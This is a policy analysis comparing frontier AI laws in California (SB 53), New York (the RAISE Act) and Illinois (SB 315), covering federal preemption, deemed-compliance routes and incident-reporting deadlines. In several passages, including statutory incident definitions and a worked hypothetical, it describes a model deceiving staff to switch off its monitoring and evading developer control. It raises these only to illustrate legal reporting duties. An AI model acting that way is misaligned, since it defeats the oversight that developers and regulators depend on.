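A thousand bills are therefore poor evidence of a patchwork of frontier laws. A bill that never passes adds almost nothing to the cost of complying with different state laws, and a law on political deepfakes doesn't change what a developer must do to comply with SB 53. The count is better evidence of legislators' interest, and so of the laws that might come later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) says that most of the 2025 bills were harmless, but reports many substantive ones in January 2026 on subjects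 including liability, pricing algorithms and chatbots, with states taking several approaches to each. A company that sells AI products in every state has reason to worry about these differences, though most of these subjects have little to do with catastrophic risk.

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 laws in 12 states specifically regulated developers or businesses using AI. Hayden sees a growing consensus in these laws. That may be too generous, because two states can share a concern about chatbots and still write rules that are costly to meet together.

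### Laws on models and laws on uses

The better case for preemption depends on what a law regulates. Ball and Rozenshtein's 2024 Lawfare article distinguished three kinds of rule. Model-level rules govern the AI model itself, for example by requiring it to be licensed or to meet a safety standard. Use-level rules govern AI in a particular setting, such as a classroom or an insurance company. Conduct-level rules forbid an act, such as fraud, regardless of the tool used. Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to preempt mainly the model-level rules, because a developer builds one model for the whole country. They thought states could reasonably differ over AI in job searches or customer service.

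Liability blurs these categories. If a state makes developers pay for fraud that their users commit, the law is nominally about fraud, but developers may have to redesign their models to comply. Ball and Rozenshtein therefore classify many liability laws as model-level. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* makes the same point about its own survey, where roughly three-quarters of the state bills dealt with uses. It concludes that a federal law limited to models would leave most state AI laws in force.

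The moratorium had no such limit. Frazier and Thierer defended a broad approach because they objected to two kinds of state law. Their example of a model-level law was the RAISE Act, which at that point required a yearly outside audit. They argued that if a handful of states copied it, developers would need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. Separate audits could be expensive, as the earlier example showed. But the version that New York's legislature passed in June had no audit requirement.

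They also criticized laws against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions like hiring and lending. They complained that terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions" were vague and would cause more trouble as more states used them. Colorado had enacted such a law, and Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed it that a state patchwork would hold back innovation and competition. This was a stronger example than RAISE because it was already law, but it was only one law. MultiState found that no state enacted a similar one in 2025, and Colorado postponed its own.

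Frazier and Thierer also criticized a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform discrimination law. If the group had succeeded, companies would have faced fewer differences between states. Frazier and Thierer objected here to what the law would require, and their objection would have applied equally to a federal statute with the same text.

The moratorium's supporters would have preferred a federal framework that displaced state rules. The moratorium was their fallback, a "learning period" in which existing consumer protection law would still apply. They cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Alvarez answers that the 1998 law covered one well-defined activity, but the moratorium reached employment, housing, health care and elections. Cantwell's list of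 laws at risk included bans on software that helps landlords set rents together, and laws that let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue. She also expected the compromise to block state limits on robocalls, which Arkansas has had since 1981, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Whether some of the laws she cited would have been blocked depended on how courts read the text. The rent-setting bans are a clearer case because they directly target automated systems, and blocking them would not have helped a developer worried about differing safety rules.

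Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the New York Times on June 5, 2025, that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for a technology that might change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he argued, states would be unable to act and the country would have no national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard for AI developers, which could then supersede state laws. He thus accepted much of the case for a single national rule, but wanted Congress to adopt it before preempting state laws. Frazier and Thierer wanted preemption first. They allowed that Congress might later require some transparency from frontier developers, but called such details "secondary" to taking the power to regulate away from the states.

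Past practice mostly supports Amodei's order. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress displaced state rules, it usually put federal rules in their place. For instance, when food companies wanted relief from differing state nutrition labels, Congress wrote demanding federal rules and let states enforce them. They also read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate on a subject unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. If they are right, the House text would have been open to a constitutional challenge. The Senate's version was probably safer because it offered states money instead of commanding them.

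Ball and Rozenshtein thought waiting was too risky, but Congress can sometimes react quickly to a state law. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. But about half the states had similar proposals pending by then, and the food industry was pushing hard for a national rule. A single state's frontier AI law might not create the same pressure, and delaying a model could cost a developer far more than a new label costs a food company.

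## California's SB 53: when federal compliance counts as state compliance

Nearly three months after the Senate removed the moratorium, California enacted SB 53, the first state law on frontier models. Senator Wiener had rebuilt his vetoed bill around disclosure. The law requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks and to report the worst incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a model's release.

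California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

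| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Can federal compliance replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | No |
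| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yes, if the state designates a federal standard |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel | No |

The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Legislature set no minimum standard for any of them, but a company must follow whatever it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer.

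SB 53 became less demanding as it moved through the Assembly. In July, committee amendments added a yearly outside audit from 2030 and limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, legislators had dropped the audit, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

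### OpenAI's request for a wider exemption

On August 11, 2025, while the Assembly was considering the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to consider developers compliant with its rules when they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The federal agency he had in mind was CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

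Lehane argued that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so separate state rules would create duplication and inconsistency. He also thought federal and European bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do," including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. Finally, he argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors.

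OpenAI (2025) publicized the letter the next day in a post that warned of "a patchwork of state rules" from the thousand bills before state legislatures. The post also asked California to spare startups, arguing, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But the July amendments had already limited SB 53 to companies with substantial revenue, so OpenAI was seeking relief for the firms it thought could afford the rules.

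The argument about expertise would be a good one against a state that planned to test models for weapons risks itself, but SB 53 instead required companies to publish documents and report incidents. A state office can receive those reports without classified information. As for inconsistency, Lehane did not name a California requirement that conflicted with the European code.

The larger problem with Lehane's proposal is that, as he worded it, a company would count as compliant with California's rules once it had signed an agreement, whether or not it kept to it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds, distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Two authorities harmonize their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but each keeps its power to enforce. Lehane was asking California to give up that power. The critic adds that the European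 code mostly directs information to regulators and customers, while SB 53 requires public disclosure, and that CAISI's agreements are voluntary, individually negotiated and focused on national security.

Although the code is voluntary, the AI Act behind it is binding, so a company that signed the code and ignored it could still face enforcement in Europe. But Californians would then depend on European officials to act, and no comparable law backs an agreement with CAISI.

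OpenAI could have answered much of this objection by asking California to accept proof of compliance instead of a signature. The Legislature took roughly that approach, but only for one duty and only for federal standards.

### How a federal report could replace a California one

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 created, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

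- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

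Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Subdivisions (h) to (j) of the section contain the deemed compliance provision, under which meeting a federal standard counts as meeting California's. It works as follows:

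1. OES identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California.
2. OES adopts a regulation designating that document. It may do this but has no duty to.
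3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares its intent to OES.
4. From then on, the developer counts as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions in step 1.

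The requirement about catastrophic risk probably excludes general federal rules, such as one on reporting data breaches. An agreement between CAISI and a single company probably wouldn't qualify either, since it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. CSIS describes CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as arrangements for evaluating models before release, which is different from reporting incidents afterwards.

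OES would have to make some hard judgments about equivalence. A federal rule might be looser than California's in allowing 30 days for a report but stricter in covering many more kinds of incident, and the statute gives no method for weighing the two.

Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance that asks developers to report all four kinds of incident to it within 10 days. OES designates the guidance in January 2027, and a large frontier developer declares that it will use it. On March 1, the developer discovers that a model used only by its own staff has deceived them to switch off its monitoring. Nobody was testing for this, and the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so it is a critical safety incident. California's own deadline would be March 16.

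| What the developer or the government does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The developer reports to the federal agency on March 8 | It has complied and need not report to OES |
| The developer reports to the federal agency on March 13 | It has violated SB 53, because it missed the federal deadline of March 11 |
| The developer reports to the federal agency on March 8 but never declared its intent to OES | It must also report to OES by March 16 |
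| In February the agency removed deception from its guidance, and OES revoked the designation | The developer must report to OES by March 16 |

The report on March 13 would have been on time under California's ordinary rule. By opting in, the developer gave up the longer deadline and made voluntary federal guidance enforceable against itself, probably with a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer might try to withdraw its declaration and report to OES before March 16, but the statute doesn't address a withdrawal after an incident. A cautious company might therefore prefer to file two reports.

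This answers the objection to OpenAI's proposal, because California does not treat a company as complying with SB 53 if it promises to follow a federal standard and then fails to. However, if the developer reports the incident to the federal agency on March 8, nothing in SB 53 ensures that California learns of it. From 2027, OES must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which could omit this one.

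The developer's other duties would continue. It would still have to follow what its published framework says about responding to incidents, and include any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use of the model in its next summary to OES. Federal compliance wouldn't remove the duty to send these summaries, because that duty comes from section 22757.12, not section 22757.13, which sets up OES's system for receiving them.

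### No route for European compliance

Singer and Phillips-Robins's (2025) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, and the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* correctly treat the provision as a rule about incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the provision more loosely in September, when it wrote that OES could designate federal documents as compliant with "this bill." The statute's words are "in compliance with this section," which also appear in the codified version on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Even if Congress required stricter safety frameworks than California does, companies would still have to produce the framework SB 53 requires, unless the federal law preempted SB 53 or the Legislature amended it.

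SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. SB 1047 contained similar clauses. If a CAISI agreement counts as such a contract and forbids a company to disclose certain test results, the company could withhold them. It would still have to meet SB 53's other requirements, so this exception is far narrower than what OpenAI wanted.

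SB 53 does not count compliance with European or other international rules as compliance with California's. A developer that meets every commitment in the EU Code of Practice and reports an incident to European authorities must still report it to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Earlier versions of the bill also did not let compliance with European rules count as state compliance. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July, incident reports went to the attorney general, and no federal or foreign report could replace them. That version mentioned international standards only as something for the attorney general to take into account when updating the definition of a large developer. The bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that later amendments moved the reports to OES and added a reference to national and international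 standards in the safety framework. By September the bill also let federal compliance count as state compliance.

These changes followed OpenAI's letter, but the letter may not have caused them. According to Government Technology, the expert group Newsom commissioned after his veto had already recommended in June that state policies keep open "critical pathways for federal action," provided the federal protection was comparable. The federal route is closer to that recommendation than to OpenAI's request.

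Some accounts overstate SB 53's reference to international standards. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as a duty to "show alignment" with those standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) refers to how a company "has incorporated" them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* goes further and says the law itself aligns with existing national and international standards, which it argues helps keep jurisdictions consistent.

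The actual duty is weaker. A company could satisfy it by accurately explaining that it follows the European code on some points and departs from it on others. Two companies could also comply by following different standards. The clause lets the public compare companies, but it does little to make California's rules consistent with anyone else's.

Companies should still be able to reuse much of their EU analysis in California, since the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law, according to CSIS. SB 53 also lets developers include the information it requires about a new model in a larger document, such as the system card many already publish at release. A company could therefore write one document for several governments, though each would judge it separately.

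California could have modeled a European route on the federal one, with a designation, a declaration and a penalty for falling short. That would have been much easier to defend than OpenAI's version, but harder to defend than the federal route, because a federal agency that receives an incident report can act to protect Californians, while a European agency has no responsibility to do so.

### Local rules and the yearly review

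SB 53 also deals with a patchwork inside California. It preempts any local rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, can't require its own safety framework from the AI companies based there. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this preemption among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

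SB 53 preempted local rules in roughly the way OpenAI wanted Congress to preempt state laws. But unlike the House moratorium, SB 53 replaced the rules it displaced with one of its own. It also preempted only local rules on the same narrow subject, so a city can still decide, for example, how its police use facial recognition.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance and regulations. Federal definitions carry more weight than Europe's, because the department must also align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

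This could remove one difference between California and federal law, namely who has to comply. If Congress defined frontier models by their capabilities instead of the computing power used to train them, the California Department of Technology would have to recommend a similar definition unless it undermined the state law. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the Legislature could still reject the recommendation. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invites public comments on all three definitions for the first review.

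Aligning SB 53 with the EU AI Act wouldn't necessarily make compliance easier for developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If California adopted the EU threshold, SB 53 would cover more models.

### Newsom's signing message and the missing federal standard

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, sent to the State Senate on September 29, Newsom (2025) presented the law as a blueprint for others, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework." He wrote that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards that maintained or exceeded SB 53's protections, California would need to take further action so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements." He claimed that SB 53 "fulfills this obligation" through its compliance pathway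 for incident reports.

That claim is too generous, because the pathway covers only one of six duties. Newsom seems to have recognized this, since he then encouraged the Legislature to watch for federal standards and align state law with them while keeping SB 53's "high bar." He was thus willing to accept federal rules in place of California's, but only if they were at least as protective. A weaker federal law would have to preempt SB 53 to displace it.

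OpenAI and Anthropic accepted SB 53 more readily than their earlier arguments might suggest. An OpenAI spokesperson called the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government," with the qualification "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's Jack Clark still thought federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork, but he praised California's framework (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). Anthropic had told the Assembly that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, and that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

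Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. The objections that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed were about the revenue threshold, trade secrets, whistleblower rules, penalties and the inflexibility of the 15-day deadline. None concerned differences between California and other states.

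OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard so far. Its reporting page, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to the state's portal and mentions no federal alternative. There may be no suitable standard to designate, since Congress has passed no law on frontier models and CSIS describes the federal framework of June 2026 as a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to models before release. A framework limited to pre-release access would not meet California's conditions, because it would set no standards for reporting incidents.

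The provision has therefore saved developers nothing yet, and it would probably save them little if OES used it. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that SB 53 sets a high bar for what companies must report, higher than earlier drafts of the bill did. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, so reports should be rare. In the earlier invented example, incident reports made up 0.5 million of the 2.6 million that State A's law cost a company each year. If a federal report removed that entire cost, 2.1 million would remain.

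Future changes to California's law could also make equivalence harder to achieve. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure that governments receive enough information about serious incidents. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law, but if the Legislature widened the reporting duty, a federal standard that matched the current one might no longer be equivalent, in which case OES would have to revoke any designation based on it.

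The provision offers very little to people who think Congress alone should regulate frontier models, because a California agency decides whether a federal standard is good enough and can decline to designate even one that is good enough. SB 53 does avoid their complaint about one state deciding for the whole country. Developers still choose what to release, although they risk a fine if they break their own published frameworks. Newsom's November recommendations would revive the complaint, because a shutdown order from California could affect users everywhere.

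The deemed compliance provision also doesn't directly address the differences between states that underlie the burden claim. OES can designate only federal documents, so a report filed in New York can't count as a company's report in California. A federal standard could still help if several states agreed to accept it, since one report would then satisfy all of them. Singer and Phillips-Robins see the provision as a template for harmonizing state and federal oversight, which is probably its most useful application. But if every state required a standard at least as strict as its own, the federal one would have to match the strictest state on every point. A federal deadline of 15 days might satisfy California, but New York, which allows 72 hours, would have little reason to accept it as equivalent.

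## New York and Illinois: how far the later state laws match California's

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December on the understanding that legislators would then change it, and most of the amended text came from SB 53. Illinois legislators then worked from both laws and added a yearly outside audit.

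### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The table compares the bill passed in June with the final text, which the New York State Senate published as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The June penalties come from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and most of the other June entries come from CSIS.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
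| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some cheaper distilled models | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of those models | Only those with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Size of catastrophe | At least 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
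| Models that evade human control | Not covered | Covered |
| Outside audit | None | None |
| Releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this category because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model released in January 2025. They dropped the category from the final text.

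Most of the changes made the law lighter. Suppose a startup spends $150 million on computing to train a model and has $200 million in revenue. The June bill would have given it the full set of duties. Under the final law it must publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework. The Act's penalties for missing reports apply only to large frontier developers, so the startup would not even face a fine for staying silent about an incident. (California's and Illinois's penalties have the same gap.)

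Two changes taken from SB 53 made the law stricter. It now sets the threshold for a catastrophe at about half as many victims as before, and it covers the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

According to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, Governor Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after the technology industry lobbied against it. She then signed the original text in return for a promise that legislators would make her changes in 2026. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that when she announced the deal, she said the changes were meant to bring New York closer to California's SB 53. The changes also removed most of what the industry disliked. It is hard to tell how far she wanted consistency and how far she wanted a lighter law, since SB 53 was lighter on nearly every point where the bills differed.

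New York calls this kind of deal a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill as it stands, and the legislature passes a second bill to correct it. As a result, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned readers in January that the statute still used the old thresholds. Hochul signed the amendment, which repealed and replaced the whole article, on March 27, 2026. Summaries written between the two signings are unreliable. JD Supra, for example, lists audits among the duties and gives a start date of July 1, 2027, but the final text has no audit requirement and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

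By June, the bill had already lost its outside audit requirement, after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. An early version also protected whistleblowers. CSIS calls the loss of that section a missed opportunity, since such protections are widely accepted and impose little burden.

Losing the ban on unreasonably risky releases was a bigger setback for the bill's supporters. CSIS illustrates the point with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that in April 2026 the company gave access only to selected organizations instead of releasing it publicly. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have released the model.

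That is a good argument for having such a ban somewhere, but a weaker one for having it in New York, because the ban would probably have had a national effect. The ban was the provision in the June bill that best fitted the claim that only Congress should regulate frontier AI, and removing it left a law mostly about documents.

### What New York kept for itself

New York's final RAISE Act largely uses the text of California's SB 53 but keeps several important New York provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The best known is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

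New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

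This is registration rather than licensing, because the office has no stated power to reject a company whose models it considers dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten safety topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. This small difference in wording may matter more than it seems. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California too, but both states require a company to follow whatever it publishes, so California's attorney general can also enforce any extra detail it adds for New York.

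The office can also write rules, and the Act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. New York is most likely to diverge from California again through these rules, since they wouldn't need a vote of the legislature.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's almost word for word. In *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), Illinois Senate Republicans describe the law as modeled on those of California and New York.

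From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it has met the Act's requirements on frameworks, model reports and honest statements. A company that crosses the $500 million threshold later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The auditor must have experience with experts on frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied," describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the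 report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that has a weak framework but follows it. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much stronger regulation in June 2026, writing that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation." In passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes, he called for qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block releases.

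CSIS worries that laws like Illinois's could discourage independent researchers from evaluating models, partly because evaluators might face penalties. The enacted Illinois text should ease the concern about penalties. It specifies what an auditor's report must contain, but its penalties for failed audits and missing documents apply only to large frontier developers.

Illinois also requires registration, in nearly the same words as New York, but every year instead of every two years. It requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither of the other laws does. It also delays the safety framework requirement until 2028, but this will probably make little difference because any company large enough to need a framework in Illinois already needs one in California.

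### The three laws side by side

The entries below are based on the enacted texts. The California entries use *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The last column shows whether the rules duplicate each other, stack or conflict, as defined earlier.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | How the rules relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties begin above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's colleges | Same as California | Duplicate |
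| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten | Duplicate, if written to New York's standard |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries | Stack |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stack |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Duplicate |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | Stack |
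| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee | Stack |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes | Stack |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Stack, as separate filings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stack |
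| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Stack |

None of these differences puts the laws in conflict. A company can comply with all three by writing a detailed framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring one auditor and registering twice.

The redaction rules also make a future conflict less likely. In the earlier hypothetical conflict, one state required full publication of a model's biological-weapons tests and another prohibited it. California and New York both let a company redact published documents as needed to comply with "any federal or state law." If another state banned publication, a company could black out the tests, explain why, and comply with both states' laws. Illinois has a similar clause, though its phrase "State law" may mean only Illinois law. Either way, Illinois allows redactions for public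 safety.

Law firms have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from these differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from SB 53 and the New York law "another unique state standard." Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard," because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Both descriptions are accurate, since New York's law differs in its details but a company can still adopt one set of practices for the whole country.

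From 2028, Illinois will have the strictest law of the three. A company that complies with it would have to do little more for California than file the same documents with another office. New York would require a second registration and perhaps a more detailed framework. The added cost of having three laws instead of one would come from these extra steps, not from the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the time before 2028 to work out how to fit Illinois into their California and New York compliance programs.

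The laws also reach well beyond companies based in the three states, so a developer could not avoid them by moving to Texas. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means effectively every major developer in the world.

### One incident in three states

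Suppose that at 10 a.m. on March 1, 2027, a large frontier developer establishes that one of its models has deceived staff in order to switch off its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by 10 a.m. on March 4. California allows 15 days, until March 16.

A report sent on the morning of March 4 would meet the deadline in all three states. One sent on March 10 would be on time in California but six days late in New York and Illinois. The company should be able to use the same text for every report, because all three states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. But it has to send that text to four recipients: California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, and both the emergency agency and the attorney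 general in Illinois.

All three laws use almost the same wording for the duty to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours. None requires the warning to go to an authority in its own state, so one call to the right agency could probably satisfy all three.

The laws also differ, more subtly, in when the reporting clock starts. California counts from "discovering" the incident. In Illinois the 72 hours begin when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York's law includes this trigger alongside a formal determination. If engineers see convincing but incomplete evidence on March 1 and confirm it on March 20, the report could be due on March 4 in New York and Illinois, while California's deadline might be as late as April 4. A company that wants to be sure of complying in all three states has to count the 72 hours from its first reasonable belief.

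The strongest objection to the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois is that three days may not be enough to understand what a model did. The laws partly address this by requiring only a short statement at first and letting the company file an amended report later. They also exempt honest, reasonable mistakes from their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Still, a company will have to pull people away from fixing the problem to decide whether it legally counts as a critical safety incident, and they will have much less time to do so than under California's law.

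A company that violates its own published framework breaks the law in every state that requires one, so it can also be punished more than once for the same failure. From 2028, a first violation could cost up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. A later violation could cost up to $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois, or $7 million in total. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $7 million is 1.4 percent of a year's revenue. The three statutes don't require the attorneys general to coordinate or to reduce one state's penalty because of another's.

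### No state accepts another state's report

Each of the three laws says its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and none treats compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own. Filing a report in New York therefore does not satisfy California's requirement, even if the same text would go to both states. Because the laws define a critical safety incident the same way, each legislature could easily fix this by accepting a copy of a report that met the shorter deadline.

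The laws allow for federal rules in different ways. California can accept a federal standard in place of its incident-reporting rules, but not its other requirements. New York adopted the same arrangement but requires a company that reports to a federal agency to send the state a copy at the same time. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California might never learn of an incident reported to the federal government.

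Illinois defers to federal standards more than California and New York do, but it sets more conditions for which standards qualify. Under a section titled "Interoperability," a company that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The state's emergency agency must designate any document that qualifies, while the California and New York offices may choose whether to do so. To qualify in Illinois, a document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's law and require outside audits at least as strict as the state's own.

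A federal rule with a 15-day deadline and no audits could probably qualify for deemed compliance only in California. If Congress shortened the deadline to 72 hours, the rule could also qualify in New York. It could qualify in Illinois only if Congress also required audits. One federal report, with a copy to New York, could then replace all four state filings. So the three deemed compliance provisions could produce something close to a single national system, but only if Congress adopted the strictest state's rule on every point they cover. Members of Congress who think the state laws go too far have no reason to support that.

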